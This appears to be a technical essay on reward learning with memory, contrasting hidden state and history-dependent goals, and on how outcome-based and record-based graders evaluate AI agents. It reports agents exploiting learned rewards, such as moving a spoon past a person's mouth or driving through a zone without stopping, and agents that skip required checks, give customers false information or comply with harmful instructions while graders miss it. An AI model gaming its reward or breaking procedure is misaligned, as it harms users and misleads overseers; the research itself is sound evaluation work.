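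A difference between the ordinary and handed-key scores does not prove that the objective is sequence-dependent, because the labeler may simply dislike detours. A reward on the physical state and action can express that dislike. The experimenter therefore also needs runs where the robot waits in the corridor instead of going to the treasure. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two pasts of equal length that end in the same physical state, and let $f$ and $g$ be two continuations. The carry-over from the past is

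$$C = \big[G(h,f) - G(h,g)\big] - \big[G(h',f) - G(h',g)\big].$$

Whenever a run's score is a sum of rewards on the physical state and action, the rewards earned in the past cancel and $C$ is 0. Suppose a labeler wants the key and deducts 0.2 for the detour to K. After a visit, the treasure run scores 0.8 and the waiting run scores −0.2. After a handover, they score 1 and 0. The treasure adds 1 either way, so there is no carry-over. A labeler who wants the visit and also deducts 0.2 for the detour gives the same scores after a visit, but scores both runs 0 after a handover, so $C$ is 1.

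### Changing how the world works

The remaining design works even if nobody can see the hidden variable. It uses the two labelers whose scores were identical in every recording. Both see only positions and give 0.6 for reaching T after visiting K, but one wants the key and the other wants the visit. If an engineer improves the gripper so that it succeeds 90% of the time, and both labelers watch enough trial pick-ups to believe it, the labeler who wants the key should raise the score to 0.9, while the other should still give 0.6.

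The new gripper changes what a visit implies about the key, so it changes the map from history to belief, but it should not change preference memory. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) counts the ability to specify rewards separately from the environment's mechanics as an advantage of expected utility theory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* likewise defines a goal as a preference over histories, with the environment determining only which histories can occur.

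The experimenter still has to choose the change carefully. If the labeler wants the visit as a courtesy to a colleague at K, and the experimenter moves both the key and the colleague to another room, the credit should move too, which would look like a change in belief about the key. Improving the gripper avoids this problem because it changes nothing else about the visit.

### Asking about the same future after different pasts

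Haskell's conditions for merging two histories also suggest a questionnaire. An experimenter can describe two pasts that end in the same scene and ask:

- After each past, which of these two continuations would you prefer?
- If the robot does the same thing next in both cases, is what follows better after one past than after the other?
- Suppose the same further event now happens in both cases. What are your answers to the first two questions now?

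Questions that compare pasts should be about what happens next. Otherwise a person might favour one past because the robot had already done something useful in it, such as washing the dishes, and a sum of rewards can capture that preference. Repeating the questions after a further event reveals effects that otherwise cancel out. For example, one past might make a person value rainy days more and sunny days less by the same amount, which would show only once the weather was known. One clear difference in the answers is informative, but equal answers support merging the pasts only for the continuations tested, because no questionnaire can cover them all.

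Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the axioms that such answers test. They add conditions on sequences to the four standard axioms of expected utility. One is memorylessness:

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M .$$

Here $\tau$ is a past, $L$ and $M$ are continuations (or lotteries over continuations) from the state where $\tau$ ends, and $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Under this rule, the past never changes which continuation the person prefers. Taking turns breaks the rule, because the labeler wants Ben to go first on Tuesday if Ana went first on Monday, and Ana to go first on Tuesday if Ben went first on Monday. For such preferences, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest state augmentation.

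Memoryless preferences may still not fit a sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, given the standard axioms, such preferences have a utility of the form

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0,$$

where $t$ is one step and $\tau$ is what follows. A step can therefore scale the value of everything after it. Suppose the robot always has the key, and a labeler values the treasure at 1 after a visit to K and 0.5 otherwise. This labeler prefers the treasure to waiting after either past, so simple choices would reveal no dependence on history. An agent could also choose well without memory, but a reward model would need memory to predict the scores. To guarantee that every $m(t)$ can be 1, and so that a sum of rewards is enough, the preferences must satisfy a stronger axiom called additivity. It requires the past to leave the strength of each preference unchanged,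 as well as its direction.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains an equivalent condition that an experimenter can present as a choice between two coins. Suppose again that the robot has the key throughout.

| Coin | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Visit K, then go to the treasure | Wait |
| B | Visit K, then wait | Go to the treasure |

Both coins give an even chance of a visit and an even chance of the treasure, so anyone who values outcomes by summing rewards on the physical state is indifferent between them. The labeler who values the treasure at 1 after a visit and 0.5 otherwise gets an average of 0.5 from coin A and 0.25 from coin B. Preferring coin A shows that the treasure's value depends on the visit, which simple choices did not show. The paper proves that, given the standard axioms, indifference in every question of this type is equivalent to additivity.

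The axioms in that paper apply to histories of observations, so either hidden state or history-dependent goals can cause a violation. If the question didn't mention that the robot has the key, a labeler who wants only the key would also choose coin A, because the visit makes the robot more likely to have the key when it reaches the treasure. When the designer observes more than the agent, the paper applies the axioms to the designer's observations. A questionnaire therefore has to describe every physical fact that the labeler might care about.

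Attitudes to risk can also affect the answers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the standard independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals, as the Allais paradox shows. Suppose a labeler wants only the key but deducts 0.2 for a visit. Coin A then gives 0.8 or 0, and coin B gives −0.2 or 1. Both average 0.4, but a cautious person may choose coin A and so seem to care about the order of events. Having people rate definite outcomes and combining the ratings into the carry-over $C$ avoids this problem, but it requires them to use a numerical scale consistently.

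### What can mislead the experimenter

A labeler may treat the path as evidence about a state the video was meant to show. Suppose a labeler cares only whether the robot has the right key, and is 95% sure it does after a visit to K but only 70% sure after a stranger hands one over. The treasure then adds 0.95 after the visit and 0.70 after the handover, a carry-over of 0.25. To test this explanation, the experimenter can show a close-up of the gripper, have the robot try the key in a test lock, and ask the labeler how likely it is that the robot has the right key. If the carry-over shrinks as the labeler becomes more certain, belief explains at least part of it.

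The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong variable. Perhaps the key zone has a mat that cleans the robot's wheels, and the labeler wants clean wheels near the treasure. History would then still be useful after the key is added to the reward model's input, and the handed-key run would score badly, even though the labeler's objective is Markovian in the physical state. It helps to list everything that a visit changes and to ask labelers for their reasons. In a simulator, the experimenter can also load the same saved state after both histories, so that everything, including the wheels, is identical when the continuation starts. The labeler needs to know this, because the earlier footage may otherwise suggest that the wheels are still dirty.

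Strange or impossible trajectories cause another kind of error. If a key suddenly appears in the gripper, people may think the video is faulty or the robot is malfunctioning. An ordinary cause, such as a person handing over the key or a grate the key can fall through, makes the run easier to understand. The experimenter can also include runs with an equally odd but irrelevant event, such as someone handing the robot a sponge, to measure how much oddness alone lowers the scores. Questions about long pasts are harder to make realistic. Haskell assumes that a person can compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one, but nobody can live through both before answering.

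### Choosing informative trials

Researchers who study active reward learning, where the learner chooses what to ask, already use several of these elements. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) infer rewards from an expert's demonstrations and choose the environments in which the expert acts. In their example, a maze has three goal squares and the expert always heads for the nearest, so repeated demonstrations in one maze would reveal only that goal. By changing the maze over three rounds, their method located all three goals and most of the dangerous squares.

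The method looks for the environment where uncertainty about the reward does the most damage:

$$\max_{T} \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

Here $T$ is the environment, $\pi$ is a policy, and $R$ is a reward drawn from the learner's current belief. $V^*$ is the best achievable return and $V^\pi$ is the policy's return. Suppose the learner thinks that the key and the visit are equally likely goals. In the ordinary room with a reliable gripper, going to K and then T is best for both goals, so the expected loss is 0. If someone moves the key to a distant shelf and leaves the robot time for only one detour, any policy fails at least one goal. The expected loss is then at least 0.5, so the method would choose this altered room. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only rewards on the state, so a designer would have to add a state variable that records the visit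 before using their method here.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) applies a similar idea to comparisons. Its method, CRED, samples several possible sets of reward weights and trains a policy for each. It then alters the environment and selects the pair of runs whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. In the key room, comparing an ordinary run with one that has neither visit nor key would not help distinguish the explanations, because both labelers prefer the ordinary run. Comparing the handed-key run with the lost-key run would help much more. If each labeler values their preferred run 3 points higher, one answer raises the probability of the right explanation from 50% to 95% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

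With ten simulated users, CRED reached the true reward within 15 rounds of questions, while the next best method took about 25. In unfamiliar grid worlds, its policies lost an average of 0.70% of the best possible reward, compared with 4.43% for the best existing method tested. The gain came from combining the two parts. The loss rose to 4.54% when the method chose runs this way but kept the environment fixed, and to 4.77% when it altered the environment but generated runs more simply. Tung and colleagues assume that the environment is fully observable and that the relevant features are known, so CRED could weigh "has the key" against "visited K" only if a designer had included both as features.

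The closest match to the questionnaire is *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), which queries an expert policy instead of a person. The method keeps a set of candidate reward machines and looks for two paths to the same state that about half the candidates treat as equivalent. If the expert acts differently after the two paths, those candidates must be wrong. In a simulated warehouse task, the version that used 100 candidates at a time found the correct machine in all 15 trials, with paths of up to 12 steps. Randomly chosen pairs had not narrowed the candidates down even with paths of 20 steps. In a patrolling task, choosing the pairs also cut the memory needed to store the informative pairs from 24.76 to 0.147 gigabytes.

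Shehab and colleagues distinguish partial observation from task structure as sources of memory. They study only task structure and leave a unified account of both to future work. In their experiments, the expert follows a reward machine by construction, so the method doesn't have to determine which source is responsible.

Stated reasons are another source of evidence. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated tasks where a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, so colour and size were as hard to separate as the visit and the key. Their method uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. It then trains the reward model to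 score the preferred run higher along that direction and to score the two runs equally in other respects.

When the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained without reasons on this task alone predicted 54.0% of preferences correctly. Training it on a second task as well, where the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy to 60.0%, and adding reasons with the new method raised it to 82.0%. Accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason increased it to 86.7%. In a set of four tasks, however, the method did slightly worse than the model without reasons at pulling the cube.

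A program wrote all these reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or costly to collect. In the key room, "it got the key first" could refer to either having the key or going to get it. Reasons are therefore most useful for suggesting which variables to manipulate. Researchers can then use the handed-key and lost-key runs to check whether the labeler's scores agree with the stated reason.

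### A study with people

No published study appears to run the full comparison on human labelers, and some recent work does not try to separate the causes. For example, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls human demonstrators "inevitably non-Markovian" because they draw on earlier observations, latent preferences and other unrecorded information. This explanation covers both causes.

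A first study could recruit 120 people, which is realistic because *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses data from 120 participants who supervised a robot arm, including 876 corrected trajectories. The labelers would watch simulated videos with a close-up of what the gripper holds. In the key room, the experimenter would assign each person a goal, either the key or the visit, to check that the designs recover a known answer. In two other scenarios, people would label according to their own preferences. In one, a robot serves lunch to Ana and Ben on two days. In the other, a robot that may have dropped a glass the day before carries glasses again.

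For each scenario, people would rate all four combinations of two pasts and two continuations on a scale from 0 to 1, in random order. In the key room they would also rate lost-key runs and runs with neither a visit nor a key. They would repeat a few ratings later to measure noise, and say how likely they thought the relevant hidden fact was. After finishing the ratings, they would give reasons for about a quarter of their answers. A short practice round, like the one in *Residual Reward Models*, would also help. Unlike in that study, the screen should not show each clip's total reward, because it would suggest an answer.

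The main result would be each person's carry-over $C$, which combines four ratings. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise in $C$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting an average carry-over of 0.15 with 80% power at the 5% level then takes about 88 people, so recruiting 120 leaves room for exclusions and some real variation between people. If the average were close to 0 and nobody dropped out, a 90% confidence interval would extend about 0.075 either way, narrow enough to rule out an average of 0.1. These figures depend on the assumed noise, which a pilot study should check.

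In the key room, the analysis could separate the possible goals with the model

$$y = a_i + b_h + T\,(c + \kappa q + \nu V + \lambda q V) + \text{error}.$$

Here $y$ is the rating, $a_i$ is labeler $i$'s general generosity and $b_h$ is the credit for the past itself. $T$ is 1 if the robot goes to the treasure and 0 if it waits, $q$ is the labeler's stated probability that the robot has the key, and $V$ is 1 after a visit to K and 0 otherwise. A labeler who wants only the key has $\kappa = 1$, one who wants only the visit has $\nu = 1$, and one who insists on a key collected from K has $\lambda = 1$. In each case the other two coefficients are 0. The experimenter should also fit the model with $q$ replaced by whether the robot actually has the key, since people may adjust their stated beliefs to justify their ratings.

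In a separate block, experimenters would hide the gripper and tell a random half of the labelers that it succeeds 60% of the time and the other half that it succeeds 90% of the time. Each group would see demonstrations that match the rate they were told. In the glasses scenario, half the labelers would see engineers fit a better gripper. This should raise low ratings only if those ratings come from doubts about the robot's skill.

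The experimenter should estimate the coefficients separately for each person, using the repeated ratings to separate real differences from noise. People may want different things, and an average could hide this. If 24 of the 120 labelers wanted the visit and the rest wanted only the key, the average carry-over would be 0.2, although no individual would have that value. The same labels can then be used to compare reward models with and without the hidden variable and history, testing them on new runs from the same people and on people whose labels were not used in training.

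## What goes wrong in reward design and evaluation when the causes are confused

A designer who can't run such a study has to guess why memory helps, and can guess wrong in two ways. Suppose the labeler wants the robot to hold the key, but the designer thinks the labeler cares about the order of events. The reward model then rewards visiting the key zone, and the agent learns to visit it whether or not it picks up the key. Or suppose the labeler wants the visit itself, but the designer thinks the reward model only lacked information about the gripper. The designer then adds a gripper sensor and removes the memory, so the reward model rewards robots that reach the treasure without visiting the key zone.

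### What each error costs

Suppose that in 85% of rooms a visit to the key zone gives the robot a key that it keeps. In 10%, the robot drops its first key on the way to the treasure but has time to fetch another. In the other 5%, someone offers it a key at the door. Reaching the treasure in the way the labeler wants is worth 1. The labeler and both reward models subtract 0.1 for the time each trip to the key zone takes. The robot can sense its gripper and remember its path, so it can do whatever its reward model rewards most. The table shows what the robot's behaviour is worth to the labeler.

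| Room | Wants the key: best possible | Wants the key: agent rewarded for the visit | Wants the visit: best possible | Wants the visit: agent rewarded for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (85%) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lost key (10%) | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Handed key (5%) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

When the labeler wants the key, rewarding the visit loses 0.9 in each lost-key room and 0.1 in each handed-key room, for an expected loss of 0.095 per run, mostly from lost keys. When the labeler wants the visit, rewarding the key has an expected loss of 0.055 per run, mostly from handed keys.

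Both figures are too optimistic, because they hold only if the robot and the rooms stay as they were in the recordings. Suppose 0.02 of the 0.1 for each trip is for the time the robot stops to grip the key. An agent rewarded for the visit can save that time by driving through the edge of the zone without stopping. It then reaches the treasure without a key unless someone hands it one, and the expected loss rises from 0.095 to 0.925. The other error can also grow if a designer who believes that only the key matters hands every robot a key at the door to save time. Every room is then a handed-key room, and a labeler who wants the visit loses 0.9 per run. In both cases the reward model's scores go up, so the change looks like an improvement.

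*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this pattern by splitting a learned reward into what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the training data. In a small example from the paper, the learned reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

### When the reward model cannot see the food

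Tien and colleagues measured how badly a reward model can fail when it lacks features that the labels depend on. They began with an easier case, where the model received every feature it needed. In the three simulated tasks, an arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program compared pairs of runs using each task's true reward. The runs came from an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, and 324 runs gave 52,326 pairs. They tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained agents on it for a million steps.

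| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Agent's success, learned reward | Agent's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the agent trained on it higher than the agent trained on the true reward (277 against 124 in feeding), so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller gap. It therefore gave even more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

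The researchers then withheld information about the food from the feeding reward model. Agents trained on the resulting reward succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model received all the relevant features. The success rate in the main experiment was only 60.3%, so results on this task vary with the set-up. The failing robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. In the training runs, a spoon near the mouth was a sign of successful feeding, much as a visit to the key zone is a sign of holding the key.

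An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time, although it couldn't observe the food either. The simulator used the food to compute that reward, so spills presumably lowered it, and the agent could learn to carry the spoon steadily without seeing what was on it. An agent can therefore act well without information that its reward model needs to judge its behavior, so testing the agent without a sensor doesn't show whether the reward model needs that sensor.

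These reward models had no memory, so the experiment measures the harm from missing state, not from mistaking its cause. A model with memory might have inferred a spill from an earlier tilt of the spoon, but it might also have found more signs for the agent to imitate.

In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counted only if the tool touched the itch far enough from its previous point of contact, without pressing too hard. The reward model received the tool's previous position and force, so its inputs contained all the necessary information, but it failed even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply once the model also received a variable recording whether the robot had scratched. An improvement after adding a variable therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing before, because the network may have been unable to work it out from its existing inputs.

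Two attempted fixes failed. Penalising the agent for straying from the training data made its behaviour worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. The agent still performed poorly after 50 rounds of extra labelling, each covering ten of its latest runs.

### Newer evidence and partial fixes

A reward model trained on human labels can also predict preferences accurately and still lead to bad behaviour. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Bakshi and Bose compared simulated robot runs themselves, without knowing which run had the higher true return. A reward model trained on 300 of these comparisons predicted 97% of held-out preferences. A planner then searched for actions that the model scored highly, starting from a policy that imitated earlier runs. The starting policy opened a drawer in all 10 of its runs, but when the planner searched hard, the drawer stayed shut in all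 20 runs.

Close comparisons seem to be part of the trouble. The labeler could not tell which run was better in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered every pair by true return, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 close pairs, it never opened the drawer, even though the remaining pairs were all ordered correctly. The planner chooses among similar plans, so it depends on the distinctions that the labels lacked.

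Labeling the planner's own runs helped. With 500 program-made labels, hard search had an average return of 504, against 898 for the starting policy. When half of the labels came from the planner's runs, the return rose to 834. This is more encouraging than Tien and colleagues' result with repeated rounds of labels, although the tasks and methods differ. In the key room, a labeler who sees only positions would keep approving an agent that drives through the edge of the zone, so new labels would expose the agent only if the labeler can see the gripper.

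Other remedies try to reduce the ambiguity itself, as Hwang and colleagues do by attaching stated reasons to preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead detects which features a person's earlier input left unsettled and directs further comparisons at them. Its rewards are weighted sums of state features from a list of candidates, so a designer would learn nothing about the visit without putting "has visited the key zone" on that list.

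### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on what the memory stands for, and so does the right response when the world changes.

| Cause | Remedy | If someone moves the key to another shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model lacks a fact that a sensor can detect | Add the sensor's reading to the input | Change nothing |
| The reward model lacks a fact that no sensor can detect | Compute a belief from history with a separate model of the world | Update the model of the world and keep the reward |
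| The labeler's objective depends on the sequence of events | Keep an explicit record of those events, for example in a reward machine | Keep both the record and the reward |
| The labeler lacks the fact | Give the labeler a better view, or model what the labeler believed | Check whether the labeler knows about the move |

A general recurrent network can fit the labels in every row, but a designer can't see from it which part to change, the way they can with a reward machine or the kind of belief Zolnouri and Cayci compute.

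The agent may need a memory of its own, as it did in the corridor example of Wu and colleagues. They give the agent its current observation and the states of the reward machine and the transition machine. Keeping the two machines separate also makes repairs easier. If a door gets a new lock, the designer can relearn only the transition machine.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, it is usually safer to keep both the sensor and the memory, and to reward the treasure only if the robot has the key *and* has made the visit. In the rooms above, this joint rule causes one unnecessary trip in each handed-key room if the labeler wants the key, an expected loss of 0.005, and one in each lost-key room if the labeler wants the visit, an expected loss of 0.01. Both losses are smaller than those from the two errors, which were 0.095 and 0.055 even before the agent or the designer made them worse.

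How sure should a designer be before choosing one explanation? Let $p$ be the probability that the labeler wants the key, $c$ the cost of a trip, and $L$ and $H$ the shares of lost-key and handed-key rooms. The joint rule has a lower expected loss than rewarding the key alone when

$$p\,cH + (1-p)\,cL \;<\; (1-p)\big[cL + (1-c)H\big], \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p < 1-c .$$

By the same reasoning, the joint rule beats rewarding the visit alone when $p > c$. With a trip cost of 0.1, a designer should therefore use the joint rule unless they are more than 90% sure of one explanation. With a trip cost of 0.3, that threshold falls to 70%. These thresholds don't depend on the shares of unusual rooms, which helps because a designer seldom knows them.

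A rule that requires both the key and the visit can still fail. The robot may have time for only one, or a detour may be dangerous. A labeler who insists on a key signed out at the zone would also object if the robot visited the zone but got its key from someone else, which the rule would allow. The designer must also write the rule by hand or collect labels on runs where the robot loses its key or is handed one, because a network can't learn from ordinary labels to require both conditions.

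Training several reward models and distrusting scores they disagree on is a less reliable substitute. This method let Bakshi and Bose's planner open the drawer in all 10 runs when a program made the labels, but in only one run when humans did. Models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake, and if they have all learned to reward the visit, they won't disagree about a robot with an empty gripper.

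### Benchmarks that delete a variable

Evaluation can also hide the confusion. Suppose a labeler wants a robot to move at one metre per second. If the input includes speed, the reward needs no memory. If the input includes only position, the labeler's goal is the same, but the reward becomes non-Markovian in the input because a model has to compare the current position with the previous one.

Many tasks that researchers call non-Markovian come from deletions like this one, including those of Early and colleagues. A good result on such a task shows that a method can handle missing state, but not that anyone cares about the order of events.

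Such a benchmark can't compare remedies for the two causes either. A belief tracker and a reward machine could both fit every label, since the deleted variable always follows from the recorded events by the same rule. One of them could fail only if the benchmark included runs where the rule breaks, such as lost-key and handed-key runs. Publishing each task in two versions, one with the complete physical state and one with the variable deleted, and collecting human labels for both would be even more informative. Researchers could then check whether memory still helps when nothing is missing from the input.

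### Why accuracy on held-out labels can miss the error

Held-out runs usually come from the same source as the training runs, so they contain the same coincidences. Suppose the robot's visit and its possession of the key agree in 99.5% of recorded runs. A reward model that rewards the wrong one of the two will still predict at least 99.5% of noise-free labels correctly. In a test set of 1,000 runs, only about five could reveal the mistake, and a few labeling errors could hide them. An agent trained on that reward may then constantly produce runs in which the visit and the key disagree.

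In Hwang and colleagues' pulling task, which used camera images, the larger cube was always red during training. A model trained without reasons predicted 100% of held-out preferences correctly, but only 5.3% after they swapped the colours of the cubes. Tien and colleagues also found that a reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% can train worse agents than one with 98.5%.

A reward model's usefulness depends on how well it ranks the options that the agent will actually choose between. Bakshi and Bose found that one of their drawer models had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's candidate plans. For a hopping robot, by contrast, the model's step-by-step scores had a correlation of just 0.08 with the true reward on the labeled data, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of 0.66 with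 their true returns.

They suggest ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, measuring how often the reward model agrees, and limiting the search accordingly. When the ranking came from true returns, this kept 86% to 94% of the starting policy's return on two tasks. The choice of evaluator matters, because a labeler who mistakes the visit for having the key will make the same mistake in the check. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the person who had supplied the training labels also ranked the 100 pairs, and in all 10 when the other researcher ranked them.

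### Comparing a reward on histories with a reward on states

If held-out labels are a poor test, one could try to compare the learned reward directly with a trusted one. Two rewards can look different but lead to the same best behaviour, for example if one gives some of the credit earlier in the run. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, a measure called EPIC first removes such differences in timing and then computes a distance from the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards:

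$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

*STARC* (2023) presents a family of measures with stronger guarantees. Two rewards rank policies similarly if and only if the STARC distance between them is small.

These measures require each reward to assign one value to each transition between states, which a reward on histories need not do. Comparing the two kinds of reward requires adding the memory to the state, so that "at the treasure" splits into four cases, with or without the key and with or without a visit. It also requires deciding how often each case occurs.

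That decision can determine the answer. The following examples count only arrivals at the treasure and ignore the timing correction. If half the arrivals have both the key and the visit and the other half have neither, the key reward and the visit reward are always equal, so $\rho = 1$ and the distance is 0. If the four combinations of key and visit are equally common, $\rho = 0$ and the distance is 0.71. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* warns that steps which can't occur distort a comparison, because their rewards are arbitrary. A designer should therefore exclude impossible cases but keep possible ones that are missing from the recordings, because those separate the key from the visit.

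Tien and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the feeding task. On the data used to learn the rewards, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than one learned from clean labels (0.165). On the states that agents reached during training, the reward learned from clean labels was closer (0.130, against 0.164 for noisy labels). It is often simpler to compare the returns that two rewards give to the same complete runs, including lost-key and handed-key runs, because then it doesn't matter when in a run each reward gives credit.

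### Grading AI agents by their results or their records

People who evaluate AI agents that use software face the same two problems. A grader that checks only the final result can't tell whether the agent followed a required procedure, and a grader that reads only the agent's record may miss part of the state the agent left behind.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a script handled every case correctly, and then inserted one fault at a time. In one fault the agent refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A language model that graded only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, which looks like partial detection. But its input was identical to the input from the corresponding clean run, so it couldn't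 have detected anything. Mohammadi therefore measures

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{the clean run it came from}),$$

which was 0 for these faults. When the same model had the full record and instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 of them and none of the 100 clean runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises that the faults inserted, it always flagged one, and it flagged the other three only once in 42 cases.

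Grading the procedure can change which model looks best. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models released in 2025 on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that mainly rewards reaching the right end state. Depending on the model and the type of business, 27% to 78% of the successful runs broke a rule, gave the customer false information or otherwise failed a check on conduct. In the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 had a higher success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking, 68% to 61%. When Cao and colleagues disqualified runs with violations, Kimi led by 27% to 16%.

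Some violations wouldn't bother a customer or a company. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a related benchmark. But 449 of 723 instances were violations of a single rule, which only forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. To learn how much people care about violations, and not just how often they occur, one would need people's judgements of runs that reach the same end state in different ways.

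A correct outcome does not always mean that an agent has succeeded, because the goal may concern more than the final state. An agent that pays a correct refund without checking eligibility has failed if the company wants staff to check first, but has only taken a risk if the company just wants correct refunds. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test is supposed to predict later behaviour, and a shortcut that works in the test may fail or do harm elsewhere.

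Outcome scores can also be wrong because the tasks themselves are flawed. Kirgis and colleagues used agents' logs to find errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks that a model could solve five times out of five, averaged over 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of these flaws may also affect Cao and colleagues' airline figures.

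A grader that reads the agent's full record can still miss harms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a grader that read the record with one that inspected the files, accounts and settings the agent left behind. Of 127 harms, both graders caught 66, only the state grader caught 33, only the record grader caught 10, and neither caught 18. In the paper's example, an agent emails a document to the right group, and the record looks routine, but the group's membership list includes an outsider. In most of the harms that only the record grader caught, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the world unchanged. The state grader also missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed.

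Counting a run as harmful if either grader flagged it caught 86% of the harms, while the record grader alone caught 60% and the state grader alone caught 78%. Combining the verdicts also raises more false alarms. Among 86 harmless runs, the record grader flagged 6 and the state grader flagged 14, so together they flagged between 14 and 20. A single grader given both sources did not do as well. It made about half as many checks as the state grader on one set of tasks and missed more harms, so Setia and colleagues recommend two separate verdicts.

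Even a detailed record can omit state. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), graders worked from screenshots and action logs without the full state of the applications, and they caught harmful side effects less often than any other type of failure.

### What an evaluation should report

For a reward model or a grader that relies on history, a reader needs the following to judge whether it has learned the right goal:

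- What the labeler, the reward model, the agent and any grader could each observe, and which variables the researchers deleted on purpose.
- How much memory improves predictions of new human labels when the input contains the full physical state, and how much it improves them without that state.
- Accuracy on runs where the competing explanations disagree, with the number of such runs and the score on the matching ordinary runs. A single average hides both.
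- How the labeler rates the trained agent's own runs, and whether the reward model ranks those runs correctly. Someone who did not supply the training labels should check a sample, and the report should count the pairs that people couldn't tell apart.
- What happens when the link between history and state changes, for example when a key moves or a tool fails.
- For AI agents, separate verdicts on the final state and on the record, with false alarms for each. The published logs should include what the grader received, its instructions and its decision.
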